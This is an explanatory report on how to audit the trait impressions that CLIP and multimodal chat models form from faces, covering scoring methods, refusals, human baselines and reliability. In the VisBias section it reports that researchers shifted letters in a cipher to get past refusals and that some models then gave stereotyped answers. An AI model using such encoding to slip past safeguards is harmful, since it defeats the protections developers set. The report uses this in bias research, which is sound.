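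If the captions share a template, the opposites score equals the neutral-baseline score for "trustworthy" minus the one for "devious", because the neutral caption cancels out. The opposites score therefore also corrects for a group's general fit with captions about people, but it doesn't show when both trait words fit a face unusually well. A face with similarities of 0.25 to "trustworthy", 0.25 to "devious" and 0.24 to the neutral caption has an opposites score of zero, but a neutral-baseline score of 0.01 for each trait. An auditor who calculated only the neutral-baseline score for "trustworthy" would wrongly conclude that CLIP favours this face. Hausladen and colleagues saw something similar when they varied the lighting, which moved scores for favourable and unfavourable traits up and down together. Calculating neutral-baseline scores for both traits is safer.

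Neither score has a natural unit, so 0.03 means little until the auditor compares it with the scores of other faces. CLIP also gives a similarity for any picture and caption, even a photograph of a chair and the word "trustworthy". A score can reveal an association inside the model, but not whether that association would affect the output of a product built on the model.

### Ratings and repeated answers

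An auditor can show a chat model one face and ask for a numerical rating. *Beauty is in the AI of the beholder* describes a test in which GPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.20 each rated the attractiveness of 102 faces from 1 to 7. Each request contained one face and no record of earlier ones. The same procedure would work for trustworthiness. Ratings put all the faces on one scale, even if the model never saw them side by side. However, a model may use the scale differently from people. These four rated the faces higher than people did and tended to avoid the ends of the scale, which leaves less room to show differences between faces.

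Chat models choose their words partly at random, so the same face can get a 4 on one run and a 5 on the next. A setting called temperature controls how much randomness there is. At the temperature used in this study, the reliability of a single run (how closely one full set of ratings agrees with another, where 1 is perfect agreement) was 0.79 for Claude and GPT, 0.70 for Gemini and only 0.32 for Grok. Averaging several runs helps, and the Spearman-Brown formula predicts by how much. If one run has reliability r, then

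reliability of the average of k runs = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Grok needed 41 runs to reach the researchers' reliability target of 0.95, since 41 × 0.32 / (1 + 40 × 0.32) = 0.95. Gemini needed nine runs, and Claude and GPT needed six each.

Adding runs of Grok brings the average closer to that model's typical answer, so its 41 runs are not equivalent to 41 human raters. People differ in taste and background, so adding more of them brings the average closer to the opinion of a population. If Grok consistently overrates a face, the average of its runs will overrate it too.

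Treating runs as separate raters can also make a chance difference between groups look certain. Suppose an auditor tests ten faces from each of two groups and runs the model 100 times on each face. The groups' average ratings differ by 0.2, and the faces within each group have typical ratings that vary with a standard deviation of 0.8. With ten faces per group, the standard error of the gap (roughly, how far chance alone would move it) is

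0.8 × √(1/10 + 1/10) ≈ 0.36

so a gap of 0.2 could easily be due to which faces the auditor happened to pick. Counting every run as an independent rating gives 1,000 ratings per group and a standard error of 0.036. The gap then looks more than five times as large as its standard error, although the auditor has still tested only 20 faces. More runs cannot make up for too few faces.

### Forced choice and the order of the options

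In a forced choice, the model must pick one of the options. Lehr and colleagues used this method when they showed GPT-4o two monkeys and asked which was more trustworthy. It can detect slight preferences that a seven-point scale would miss, since the model may pick one face more often even if it rates both a 4. However, it does not show how trustworthy the model finds either face, because the model has to choose even when both seem equally trustworthy. The results also depend on which faces are paired. Kramer's 2025 study of ChatGPT, as *Beauty is in the AI of the beholder* describes it, used pairs from the extremes of each trait. The study showed that ChatGPT could separate high from low much as people do, but not how it would judge faces in the middle.

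A model may also tend to pick whichever picture comes first. For example, an auditor might show a model 100 pairs, each with one White and one Black face, and ask which face looks more trustworthy. The model might pick the White face in 80 pairs when it comes first, but in only 40 when it comes second. An auditor who used only one order would report either a strong preference for White faces or a weaker preference for Black faces, depending on the order. Counterbalancing means using both orders equally often and averaging the results, which here gives (80 + 40) / 200 = 60% for the White face. The same answers also show the order effect, since the model chose the first picture 80 + 60 = 140 times out of 200, or 70%.

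Averaging the results from both picture orders can still hide a bias toward one position. A model that always picks the first picture would choose the White face every time in one order and never in the other, for an average of 50%. A model with no preference for either face or position would also average about 50%. Reporting the result for each order separately distinguishes the two models.

Forced choice also works with one face and two labels. Gulati, D'Incà and colleagues (2025), in *Beauty and the Bias*, asked seven open-source models questions such as whether the person in a picture was "(a) confident or (b) insecure". They varied which label came first and whether the closing instruction mentioned (a) or (b) first, giving four versions of each question. They ran each version with three random seeds, and a face's score for a label was the share of the 12 answers that chose it. With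 91 label pairs and 924 images, this came to just over seven million prompts across the seven models.

Gulati and colleagues allowed no neutral answer because it would have made bias harder to measure. They argue that people expect general-purpose models to respond, and that any biases will show up whether or not the makers designed the models for such questions. That is a good reason to use forced choice to find associations, but a weaker basis for estimating how often users would encounter them. Suppose a model answers "cannot tell" for 950 of 1,000 pairs when it has that option, and favours the White face in 40 of the other 50. Without the option, it might favour the White face in 800 pairs. The model favours the White face in 80% of its choices either way, but it makes 50 unfounded judgments with the option and 1,000 without it.

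A forced-choice test can't measure how often a model judges character from a face, because it requires a judgment every time. This limitation matters most to an auditor who regards any such judgment as a bias. Repeating the test with "the photograph does not show this" among the answers would measure how often the model still makes one.

### The probability of "yes"

Before producing each word, a chat model assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, to every token, which may be only part of a word). If the question is "Is this person trustworthy?", the auditor can read the probabilities of "yes" and "no" directly and calculate

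yes-probability = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

Reading the model's probabilities can reveal differences that don't appear in its written answers. If a model always gave the more probable answer, it would normally answer "yes" for both a face with a yes-probability of 0.55 and one with 0.90. The method also needs only one pass per wording, without averaging over random runs. However, it requires access to the probabilities, which many commercial services restrict.

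Dividing P(yes) by P(yes) + P(no) can hide a refusal. Suppose "yes" has a probability of 0.06 and "no" 0.04, and the other 0.90 goes to openings such as "I can't". The result is 0.06 / 0.10 = 0.60, the same as for a model that puts 0.60 on "yes" and 0.40 on "no". The auditor should therefore also report P(yes) + P(no).

Some models also tend to answer "yes" whatever the question. If a face gets 0.70 for "trustworthy" and 0.60 for "untrustworthy", much of the 0.70 probably reflects this tendency. Asking both questions reveals it, and the GRAS benchmark, a test of demographic bias, varies its wording more widely. Negated questions are less of a problem here than with CLIP, because multimodal chat models are typically good at simple yes-or-no questions about images, according to Sammani and colleagues.

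### Free description

The auditor can also ask the model to describe photographs and check whether the descriptions mention character, for example by calling one applicant "confident" and another "reserved". This is closer to ordinary use than asking for a rating, and the question names no trait, so the model makes any such judgment unprompted.

Free descriptions are hard to analyze because the auditor has to decide which words count as trait impressions. Many descriptions will contain none, so the method needs far more answers than a rating scale does. Differences in wording between groups may also have causes other than stereotyping. If one group's photographs happen to show more smiles, both "smiling", which is an observation, and "friendly", which is an inference, will appear more often in that group's descriptions.

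### Refusals as data

Chat models sometimes refuse to judge a face, and dropping those cases can create a gap between groups or hide one. Take two groups of 100 faces. In each group, the model's ratings would be 5 for half the faces and 3 for the other half, an average of 4. Now suppose that it rates every face in group A but refuses 40 of the faces in group B that it would have rated 3. The average of the remaining answers for group B is

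(50 × 5 + 10 × 3) / 60 ≈ 4.67

The auditor would report a gap of 0.67 in favour of group B, although the underlying ratings do not differ. If the refusals had been spread evenly across high and low ratings, the average would have stayed at 4, but the model would still have treated the groups differently by refusing 40% of one and none of the other.

In a real audit, nobody knows what the missing ratings would have been, but the auditor can calculate the range of possible averages. On a scale from 1 to 7, giving all 40 missing faces a 1 lowers group B's average to 3.2, and giving them all a 7 raises it to 5.6. The gap could therefore be anything from 0.8 in favour of group A to 1.6 in favour of group B. The answers alone cannot show which group the model rates higher, so any report of the gap should also include each group's refusal rate.

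Refusals can be concentrated on a few faces even when the overall refusal rate is low. In the attractiveness study, the four models refused 10 of 6,324 requests. All ten refusals came from Claude and concerned three faces. Claude was shown each of these faces six times, so it refused more than half of the requests about them. The researchers averaged the remaining ratings.

The refusal rate was low partly because the researchers added an instruction to reply only with a number, after some models had refused in pilot tests. *Beauty is in the AI of the beholder* describes its settings as close to what a typical user encounters, but a typical user does not add that instruction and might get more refusals. Gulati and colleagues avoided the problem by testing only open-source models. They left out GPT-4 because its safeguards often block questions about a single face, and because the terms of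 their face datasets forbid sending the images to such services.

### VisBias: direct questions and indirect tasks

A model may refuse a direct question but still reveal the same association in an indirect task. *VISBIAS* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on GPT-4V, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, LLaMA 3.2 Vision and LLaVA 1.6. It used 700 photographs collected through Google Images, ten for each combination of two genders, five racial groups and seven occupations. The direct questions were about income, education, politics and religion rather than trustworthiness, but the same problem applies because a face is a poor guide to any of these.

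In the multiple-choice task, the model chose an answer about one person, such as their income bracket. GPT-4o refused every question, GPT-4V refused 99.7% and Gemini 98.8%. Huang and colleagues then rewrote the questions in a cipher that shifts each letter three places along the alphabet, a known way to get past safeguards. GPT-4o still refused, but GPT-4V and Gemini answered, and both associated higher education with men more often than with women. Gemini also assigned men higher incomes, as did LLaVA, which had answered without the cipher.

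Huang and colleagues count a refusal as unbiased. This is reasonable for measuring what users receive, because a refusal gives them no stereotyped answer. But a refusal does not show that the model lacks the stereotype, as the answers to the coded questions make clear.

In the other direct task, Huang and colleagues showed the models pictures of two people with the same occupation and asked, for example, whether the first was more educated than the second. All five models answered, including the three that had refused nearly all the multiple-choice questions. The researchers then swapped the pictures and reworded the question to ask the reverse. They treat differing answers as the sign of bias, because a model that judges one person to be more educated should answer "yes" once and "no" once, while a model that answers "no" both times has ranked neither above the other.

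| Model | Income | Income, with cipher | Education | Education, with cipher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5 | 21 | 1 | 8 |
| LLaMA 3.2 Vision | 8 | – | 1 | – |
| LLaVA 1.6 | 0 | 2 | 15 | 8 |

The numbers show for how many of the 70 pairs of people the two answers differed, meaning that a model ranked one person above the other. That is already a fault if a photograph gives no basis for the ranking. The numbers do not show whether the rankings favoured any race or gender.

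For the indirect tasks, Huang and colleagues had the models and the image generator Midjourney write 16 descriptions of each photograph, then looked for words that appeared unusually often for one group. "Doctor" was mainly associated with men and "nurse" with women, although the set contained equal numbers of male and female doctors and nurses. "Muslim" appeared only in descriptions of Middle Eastern people. Some other words, such as "hijab" or "laptop", described the scene, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that clothing and backgrounds may account for part of the pattern.

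In the form-filling task, the model received a picture of a personal information form, with no face, and had to guess the missing entries. The form had 20 fields, five of them already filled in at random. LLaMA mostly refused and LLaVA often could not complete the form, which left GPT-4V, GPT-4o and Gemini. Huang and colleagues found 370 strong links between entries. Because some links are harmless (a child is usually a student), they asked people to rate how socially biased each one was. The raters judged most of the links at least moderately biased. For instance, the models tended to enter Buddhism as the religion of Asian people, and to give people in creative jobs the same personality type and painting as a hobby.

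Huang and colleagues conclude that bias was modest in the direct tasks and stronger in the indirect ones, particularly form-filling. The results show that a model can pass a direct test and still produce stereotypes elsewhere. GPT-4o refused every multiple-choice question and almost never ranked one person above another, yet it filled in forms in stereotyped ways. How much stronger the indirect bias is remains unclear, because each task had its own measure and counting refusals as unbiased improved the direct scores. The form results also come from written entries such as "Asian", so they don't show what the models infer from a face. A closer comparison would use the same faces and the same trait throughout, for example by asking for a trustworthiness rating in one test and a character reference in another.

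## Comparing a model's impressions with human ratings

Auditors test whether a model judges faces as people do by comparing its scores with a human baseline, the ratings that people gave the same faces. A model that agrees closely with the baseline may still be unfair or inaccurate, because it may have copied people's prejudices along with their impressions. Agreement also depends partly on who rated the faces and how many people rated each one.

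### Two sets of rated faces

Peterson and colleagues generated about 10,000 portraits for One Million Impressions with StyleGAN2, an image-generating network trained on 70,000 photographs from Flickr. They threw out pictures with distorted features, stray hands or other visible faults and kept the first 1,004 that passed. The faces vary in age, expression, lighting and background, much as snapshots do.

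The researchers recruited 4,157 raters through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay. About 71% of the raters described themselves as White and 11% as Black, and their average age was about 39. In each session, a rater saw 25 example faces and then placed 100 faces on a sliding scale for a single attribute, with 20 repeats to check consistency. The researchers did not define the attributes, so raters decided for themselves what words such as "trustworthy" meant. At least 30 people rated each face on each of the 34 attributes.

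Peterson and colleagues also tested whether the impressions carried over to other faces and other raters. They used their predictor to move 50 synthetic faces and 50 photographs of real people up or down by half a standard deviation on one of ten attributes, and about 1,000 new people rated the results. Ratings rose with the intended level in 19 of the 20 experiments, all except the one on how familiar the real faces looked.

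The Chicago Face Database contains photographs of real people. In *Gender differences in face-based trait perception and social decision making*, He and Yu (2021) analysed a version with 307 women's faces and 290 men's. About a third of the people are Black, 30% are White, and the rest are East Asian or Hispanic in nearly equal numbers. In the standard photographs, they look at the camera with neutral expressions, wearing grey T-shirts against a white background. American raters scored the faces on traits including trustworthiness, dominance and attractiveness.

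The plain Chicago photographs make it easier to attribute a rating to the face itself. In One Million Impressions, a rater may have reacted to a hat or to dark lighting, as Peterson and colleagues acknowledge. Their image generator also produced too few Black faces, which makes the set less useful for comparing racial groups. However, the generated faces are closer to the pictures that people upload, and no real person has to appear in a public dataset as "smug" or "untrustworthy".

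### Prejudice in the baseline

In the Chicago ratings, people who looked more dominant tended to look less trustworthy, and He and Yu found that this relationship was much stronger for women. The correlation between the two ratings was −0.42 for women's faces and −0.16 for men's. This means that a woman who looks one standard deviation more dominant than the average woman has an expected trustworthiness rating 0.42 standard deviations below the women's average, compared with 0.16 below the men's average for a man who looks equally dominant relative to other men.

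This difference could arise even if raters applied the same standard to everyone, because women's and men's faces differ physically. He and Yu tested that explanation by fitting weighted sums of facial features to the ratings. When they used the same weights for both genders, the predicted ratings correlated at −0.26 for women and men alike, which did not reproduce the difference. Separate weights came closer. He and Yu infer that people rely on different features when they judge women and men, but a common standard more complicated than a weighted sum might also fit the data.

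He and Yu then asked students which women's faces they would prefer in an election or for a job. Looking trustworthy helped most, and looking dominant helped a little. When the researchers applied the students' weights for the two traits to 200 Chicago faces that looked more trustworthy than average, seven of the ten highest-scoring faces (the top 5%) were men. Ten faces is a small number, and the calculation assumes that voters and employers weigh the two traits the same way for men, which the experiment did not test.

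The human baselines contain other associations too. *Beauty is in the ELBO of the Beholder* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.559 between attractiveness and trustworthiness in the Chicago ratings, which is consistent with a halo effect. According to Chicago Booth Review's *Looking for a Trustworthy Face?* (2022), the One Million Impressions raters found a face more familiar the bigger its smile and the whiter its complexion. They also tended to see a round, chubby face under a baseball cap as unintelligent.

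A model that reproduced the Chicago ratings exactly would penalise dominant-looking women more than dominant-looking men.

The correlation between traits also depends on which faces are rated. Dominance and trustworthiness correlate at −0.81 in One Million Impressions, far more strongly than for either gender in the Chicago set. If a model's ratings of the two traits correlated at −0.4, that would be close to the human correlation for women in the Chicago set but much too weak for One Million Impressions. An auditor therefore needs to run the model on the same faces that people rated, rather than compare its ratings with a correlation published for another set.

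### How reliability limits agreement

Inter-rater reliability is usually low for a single rater and much higher for an average. If two people's ratings of the same faces typically correlate at 0.2, the single-rater reliability is 0.2. The Spearman-Brown formula, which also predicts how much averaging repeated runs of a chat model helps, gives the reliability of the average of 30 raters:

30 × 0.2 / (1 + 29 × 0.2) = 6 / 6.8 ≈ 0.88

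If another 30 similar people rated the faces, their average ratings would correlate at about 0.88 with the first group's, although any two individuals' ratings share only 4% of their variance.

Even a model that knew the population's average opinion of every face could not match the 30 raters perfectly, because their average still contains some chance variation. The highest correlation to expect is the square root of the reliability, here √0.88 ≈ 0.94. With the same single-rater reliability, other numbers of raters give these limits:

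| Raters per face | Reliability of the average | Highest expected correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| 30 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 0.98 |

Suppose a model's scores would correlate at 0.80 with the average opinion of the whole population. The same model would be expected to correlate at about 0.60 with the average of five raters (0.80 × 0.75, where 0.75 is the limit for five raters) and at about 0.75 with the average of 30. Dividing each observed correlation by its limit recovers the 0.80, so a report should give the reliability of the human baseline along with the raw correlation.

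Inconsistency in the model's ratings lowers the limit further. In the attractiveness study that compared four chat models, a single run of Grok had a reliability of 0.32, so its correlation with even perfectly reliable human ratings could not be expected to exceed √0.32 ≈ 0.57.

Peterson and colleagues estimated a ceiling on model performance for each attribute by splitting every face's ratings into random halves, averaging each half and squaring the correlation between the two sets of averages. They repeated this 100 times. Each half contained only about 15 raters, so this ceiling is lower than the one for the averages of all 30. For example, if single-rater reliability were 0.2, the halves would correlate at 0.79, giving a ceiling of 62% of the variance, but a perfect predictor would explain about 88% of the variance in the 30-rater averages. A model close to the split-half ceiling may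 therefore still have room to improve.

These estimates help to show why a model does badly on an attribute. Peterson and colleagues' model predicted poorly how familiar a face would look, but it came close to the ceiling, so the main problem was disagreement among raters. It fell much further below the ceiling on attributes such as "Black", which raters judged more consistently. Peterson and colleagues suspect that the shortage of Black faces contributed to this gap.

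Averaging ratings across people removes real differences in taste as well as error. Two earlier studies cited in *Beauty is in the AI of the beholder* estimated that shared taste accounts for roughly 60% of the variance in attractiveness ratings and individual taste for the other 40%. A model that closely matches the average may therefore poorly predict a particular viewer's judgment. According to *Face evaluation*, Todorov did not foresee the importance of such individual differences in a 2008 paper, although a few researchers had drawn attention to them.

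### What CLIP models learn from more captions

Wolfe and colleagues compared CLIP models with One Million Impressions by rank correlation, which is 1 when a model and the raters put the faces in the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated. They used 27 models, nine for each of three dataset sizes, to study the effect of training data. The table gives the average rank correlation for six of the 34 attributes.

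| Attribute | 80 million captioned images | 400 million | 2.3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Attractive | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Smart | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Outgoing | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| Trustworthy | −0.06 | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| Dominant | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.11 |

Even the models trained on the least data ranked faces by happiness much as people do. Agreement with people on trustworthiness was practically absent except in models trained on the largest dataset, and agreement on dominance hardly appeared. Models trained on the same amount of data also differed a good deal, so an auditor can't infer a particular model's impressions from the size of its training set. In the largest-data group, the best model reached 0.59 for trustworthiness and 0.47 for dominance.

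Wolfe and colleagues found that the more people agreed with one another about a trait, the more the models tended to agree with people (correlations of 0.72 to 0.76). Noise in the human averages probably explains only a little of this link. With 30 raters, lowering the single-rater reliability from 0.6 to 0.1 reduces the highest correlation expected between a model's ratings and the human averages from 0.99 to 0.88. The models' actual agreement with people varied far more, from 0.88 for happiness to 0.11 for dominance.

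Wolfe and colleagues attribute the models' agreement with human raters to how widely a society shares an impression. But the visibility of an attribute could explain both that agreement and the raters' agreement with each other. People agree about who is smiling because they can see it, and they mention smiles in captions for the same reason. The two explanations predict much the same results for most attributes, but not for race. Wolfe and colleagues note that the models did worse on "Black" and "White" than the raters' agreement would suggest. Models trained on the largest dataset averaged 0.41 for "Black" and 0.00 for "White". Perhaps caption writers seldom mention that someone is White because they treat it as the default. If so, models match a widely shared perception only when people also write it down.

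A low correlation can also result from poorly worded captions. For "alert", the average correlation became more negative with more data, going from −0.14 with the smallest dataset to −0.29 with the largest. The captions that Wolfe and colleagues used may not have matched what the raters understood by "alert". Dominance could have a similar problem if training captions use the word more often for winning teams than for faces. The correlation near 0.1 therefore does not prove that CLIP has no human-like impression of who looks powerful.

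Wolfe and colleagues also ran a regression on all 918 combinations of the 27 models and 34 attributes. Agreement among the human raters and dataset size predicted how closely a model matched the raters, while model size and the total number of training examples did not. Some models saw the same data many times. A model trained on 34 billion examples would go through the smallest set, which has 80 million, about 425 times but the largest set only about 15 times. Yet no model trained on the smallest set exceeded 0.15 for trustworthiness. The impression apparently came from a larger and more varied collection of captions rather than from repetition.

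This is fairly good evidence that the impressions come from the training data rather than from the design of the models. It is weaker than 918 independent data points would be, because the same 34 attributes recur for every model and the models are closely related. Wolfe and colleagues also did not trace the impression of trustworthiness to particular captions. A more direct test would be to remove captions that describe people's character, retrain the model and check whether its agreement with the raters falls.

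A model's ratings of a trait can also match people's but correlate differently with other traits. In a widely used type of CLIP model trained on the largest dataset, faces that scored high for trustworthiness also tended to score high for looking smart and happy. In the human ratings, trustworthiness correlated with looking cute instead, and its correlation with looking smart was only 0.02. An auditor who checked only trustworthiness would miss this difference.

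### How the caption changes the agreement

*Understanding Human-Like Biases in VLMs via Subjective Face Analytics* (Roygaga and Bharati, 2026) concludes that the scores of CLIP-like models align with human ratings of attributes such as trustworthiness. Its detailed results support this conclusion much better for some captions than for others.

Roygaga and Bharati took pairs of faces and counted how often a model's scores put them in the same order as the human ratings. Guessing would give 50% agreement. They first used a plain caption, such as "a photo of a trustworthy face", then replaced it with five captions that a chat model wrote about how the trait appeared in that face. The table gives the range across six CLIP-like models, with tailored captions from the chat model InternVL2-8B.

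| Trait and faces | Plain caption | Tailored captions |
|---|---|---|
| Attractive, Chicago | 51–64% | 74–80% |
| Attractive, One Million Impressions | 58–70% | 76–82% |
| Trustworthy, Chicago | 42–51% | 63–71% |
| Trustworthy, One Million Impressions | 33–58% | 72–79% |
| Dominant, Chicago | 47–55% | 61–70% |
| Dominant, One Million Impressions | 45–59% | 55–61% |

A formula makes these percentages easier to compare with correlations. If the model's scores and the human ratings both follow bell curves and correlate at r, then for randomly chosen pairs

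share of pairs in the same order = 1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

with the arcsine in radians. A share of 50% corresponds to a correlation of zero, and 71% corresponds to about 0.6.

With the plain caption, none of the six models ranked the Chicago faces by trustworthiness noticeably better than chance. Part of the reason may be that Roygaga and Bharati scored each face by its similarity to a single caption, without subtracting how well the face matches captions about people in general.

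The tailored captions raised agreement with human ratings considerably, but it is unclear which model produced the gain. If InternVL2 describes a face as kind and open, the caption already contains an impression, and the CLIP-like model only has to match it to the picture. The higher agreement may therefore reflect InternVL2's impressions as much as those of the model under test. An auditor who wants to know what CLIP itself has learned should use the same captions for every face.

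### Why easy pairs produce high agreement

In *Comparing ChatGPT with human judgements of social traits from face photographs*, Kramer (2025) showed ChatGPT pairs of faces from the Chicago Face Database and made it choose between them. In each pair, people had rated one face high and the other low for attractiveness, dominance or trustworthiness. ChatGPT agreed with the human ratings on more than 85% of 360 pairs, according to Dolan (2025) in *ChatGPT’s social trait judgments align with human impressions, study finds*. ChatGPT is unlikely to have memorised these faces, because the image files are not openly available online.

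In a follow-up experiment, ChatGPT and 63 people each rated 40 White faces for attractiveness from 1 to 7. ChatGPT's ratings had a correlation of about 0.52 with the people's average ratings and about 0.36 with individual people's ratings. These results are compatible with the 85% figure, though they look much less impressive.

By the formula above, a correlation of 0.52 puts randomly chosen pairs in the right order about 67% of the time. Now take pairs in which people rated one face 1.5 standard deviations above average and the other 1.5 below. The expected difference between the model's two scores, in standard deviations, is

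0.52 × 3 = 1.56

and chance variation in that difference has a standard deviation of

√(2 × (1 − 0.52²)) ≈ 1.21

When people rated two faces very differently, a model that only moderately matches human ratings across all faces will still choose the higher-rated face about 90% of the time. Agreement of 85% or 90% on such pairs may therefore reflect only a moderate match overall. Dolan notes that agreement on trustworthiness and dominance was lower when the human ratings of the two faces were close.

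The correlation of 0.52 is uncertain because it is based on only 40 faces, and its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.25 to 0.72. ChatGPT was also less consistent than people. Its two sets of ratings correlated at 0.64, compared with an average of 0.74 when people rated the same faces twice. This inconsistency probably explains some of its disagreement with the human average.

Kramer also used extreme pairs to look for racial bias. He matched the highest-rated faces of one race with the lowest-rated faces of another, and ChatGPT chose the higher-rated face in 58 of 60 pairs. This is evidence against what Kramer calls "an extreme form of race bias", a preference strong enough to override a very large difference in ratings. A model that rated every Black face slightly lower than people did would still choose the higher-rated face in nearly all of these pairs.

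Kramer also reports a halo effect, in which ChatGPT judged more attractive faces to be more confident, intelligent and sociable. According to Dolan, it chose the more attractive face for at least one of these three qualities in 92.5% of comparisons. Tossing a coin for each quality would produce at least one such choice 87.5% of the time (1 − 0.5³), so the figure is only five percentage points above chance. The halo effect may well be real, but the share of choices for each quality separately would be much better evidence.

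### Ranking faces and rating them

A model can rank faces in the same order as people do and still rate them all too high. *Beauty is in the AI of the beholder* found this pattern when it compared chat models' attractiveness ratings of 102 photographs from the Face Research Lab London Set with ratings from 2,513 people. About two-thirds of the faces were White, and the human raters were mostly women, with an average age of 27. Qoves, a company that sells beauty advice, ran the study. Attractiveness is not a character trait, but the same problem can affect any trait that a model rates on a scale.

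People gave the faces an average of 3.02 out of 7. The models' averages were higher, at 4.41 for GPT-5.3, 4.53 for Claude Sonnet 4, 4.69 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.21 for Grok 4.20. But the models ranked the faces much as people did. Their rank correlations with the human averages were between 0.74 and 0.76, except for Grok's, which was 0.58.

A rank correlation compares only the order of ratings, so the study also used an intraclass correlation, which also depends on how close the ratings are in size. Suppose that people rate three faces 2, 3 and 4 and a model rates them 4, 5 and 6. The rank correlation is 1, but the intraclass correlation is only 0.33, because each of the model's ratings is two points higher than the human rating. In the study, the intraclass correlations between models and individual people ranged from 0.08 for Grok to 0.19, compared with 0.27 between one person and another.

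On rank order alone, the models seem to agree with individual raters better than the raters agree with one another. GPT, Claude and Gemini correlated with individual raters at 0.43 to 0.46, whereas individual raters correlated with one another at only 0.35. This can happen because personal taste affects both sets of ratings when two people are compared, but only one set when a person is compared with a model. Averaging several runs also removed most of each model's random variation.

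A fairer comparison is to work out how many people's ratings must be averaged to match the overall human average as closely as a model does. With a single-rater reliability of 0.35, one person's ratings should correlate with the overall average at √0.35 ≈ 0.59, which is what the study found. The average of two people should reach about 0.72 and the average of three about 0.79. The three better models, at around 0.75, therefore did about as well as two or three people averaged together. Grok did about as well as one person, but only with 41 runs. Asking it once about each face would give ratings that correlated at about 0.34 with the human average.

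The models rated the faces as more attractive than people did, but the study can't show that they misjudged how attractive the faces were. Saying that the models "overrate" faces assumes that the human ratings are correct. The scale ran from "much less attractive than average" to "much more attractive than average", so a group of typical faces should average about 4. People's ratings averaged nearly a point below that, while GPT's averaged 4.41, which is closer.

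Other studies also find that AI and human ratings rank faces similarly but differ in level. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Focus Group Rating of Facial Attractiveness* compared ratings from five face-rating websites with those from surgical residents for 40 computer-generated faces of White women. According to *Beauty is in the AI of the beholder*, all five websites gave higher ratings than the residents did, although the two sets of ratings correlated strongly.

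Munkwitz, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Perception of Power*, found a similar result for ratings of how powerful a person looks. ChatGPT-5 and 47 people rated official portraits of 20 White women in the US Senate. ChatGPT's ratings were higher overall, and its ranking of the portraits correlated with the human ranking at 0.533. With 20 portraits, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. The researchers anonymised the portraits, but senators are public figures, and if ChatGPT recognised any of them, their office might have influenced its ratings.

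The level of the ratings matters when users see the number or when a rule depends on it. If a company accepted every face rated 4 or higher, it would probably accept most of the London faces using Grok's ratings, but it would reject most of them using the average human rater's. The level doesn't matter for an app that only sorts a user's photographs from most to least attractive, because adding a point to every rating wouldn't change the order.

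Subtracting a constant from the model's ratings would correct the average but can leave errors that differ by group. People in the London study rated men's faces 0.65 points lower than women's after the researchers accounted for age and ethnicity, while GPT rated them only 0.22 points lower. Lowering all of GPT's ratings by 1.39 points would match its average to the human one but leave men about 0.2 points too high and women about 0.2 too low. Relative to White faces, all four models also rated Black faces 0.34 to 0.44 points more favourably than people did. The set contains only about 13 Black faces, and the researchers warn that the ethnic differences probably reflect the particular faces in it. An auditor should therefore first decide whether the model ought to reproduce the human gap, then check any correction separately for each group.

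## Testing for exaggeration and for effects on decisions

A model can rank faces in the same order as people and still respond more strongly than they do to the features that make a face look competent or trustworthy. An auditor needs faces that differ by a known amount in those features to detect this exaggeration. The auditor also needs to know whether a model's impressions of faces affect its recommendations about whom to hire or whose company to invest in. Lehr and colleagues studied both exaggeration and effects on decisions in 13 experiments with 7,999 trials in total.

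### Faces that differ by a known amount

The experiments used computer-generated faces that earlier researchers had morphed to look more or less competent, or more or less trustworthy. Lehr and colleagues took three pairs of versions of each of ten base faces. The two versions in a pair differed by 2, 4 or 6 standard deviations (SD) in the relevant features. Versions 2 SD apart look much alike, while a difference of 6 SD is easy to see.

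In the competence experiment, GPT-4o saw each of the 30 pairs of faces 20 times. It had to choose the more competent person in half of the trials and the more incompetent one in the other half, and each face came first equally often. Lehr and colleagues counted a choice as "expected" if it agreed with how people typically rate the faces. GPT-4o made the expected choice in 87.83% of the 600 trials. In the equivalent test of trustworthiness, the rate was 72.67%.

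In further experiments, GPT-4o was asked other questions about the same faces. Some were about related traits, such as "hardworking" and "careless" for the competence faces or "sincere" and "selfish" for the trustworthiness faces. Others were about crimes and high-stakes decisions. The table shows how often GPT-4o made the expected choice.

| Question put to GPT-4o | 2 SD apart | 4 SD | 6 SD | All pairs |
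|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | 70.00% | 95.50% | 98.00% | 87.83% |
| Six traits related to competence | 56.94% | 81.39% | 85.56% | 74.63% |
| Hiring and investment decisions | 48.33% | 87.78% | 89.44% | 75.19% |
| Trustworthiness | 53.00% | 68.00% | 97.00% | 72.67% |
| Six traits related to trustworthiness | 56.94% | 71.67% | 91.39% | 73.33% |
| Serious crimes | 52.78% | 62.22% | 91.11% | 68.70% |

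The results for the closest pairs are less certain than they look. Lehr and colleagues found that the rate of 56.94% differed significantly from chance, but their test treated every trial as independent, and each distance involved only ten pairs of faces. If GPT-4o tended to repeat its answer each time it saw a pair, the same rate could mean that about six of the ten pairs went the expected way, which would often happen by chance. The results at 6 SD do not have this problem. GPT-4o could reach 98% over ten pairs only by mostly making the expected choice on every pair, and a model with no real preference would do that about one time in a thousand.

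GPT-4o also made the expected choice more often for favourable words (about 80% of trials) than for unfavourable ones (about 72%). An audit using only favourable words, such as "competent", would therefore find a larger effect than one using only unfavourable words, such as "incompetent".

GPT-4o may have seen these faces and their ratings during training. To check, Lehr and colleagues showed it each face and asked where the image came from. It recognised the faces as computer-generated but never identified their source or mentioned research on trust or competence. This is weak evidence against prior exposure, because a model may be unable to name the source of something that influenced it. Lehr and colleagues also point out that a model that had memorised each face should tell close pairs apart as easily as distant ones, which GPT-4o did not. But a rough memory of the ratings would also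 make close pairs harder to tell apart.

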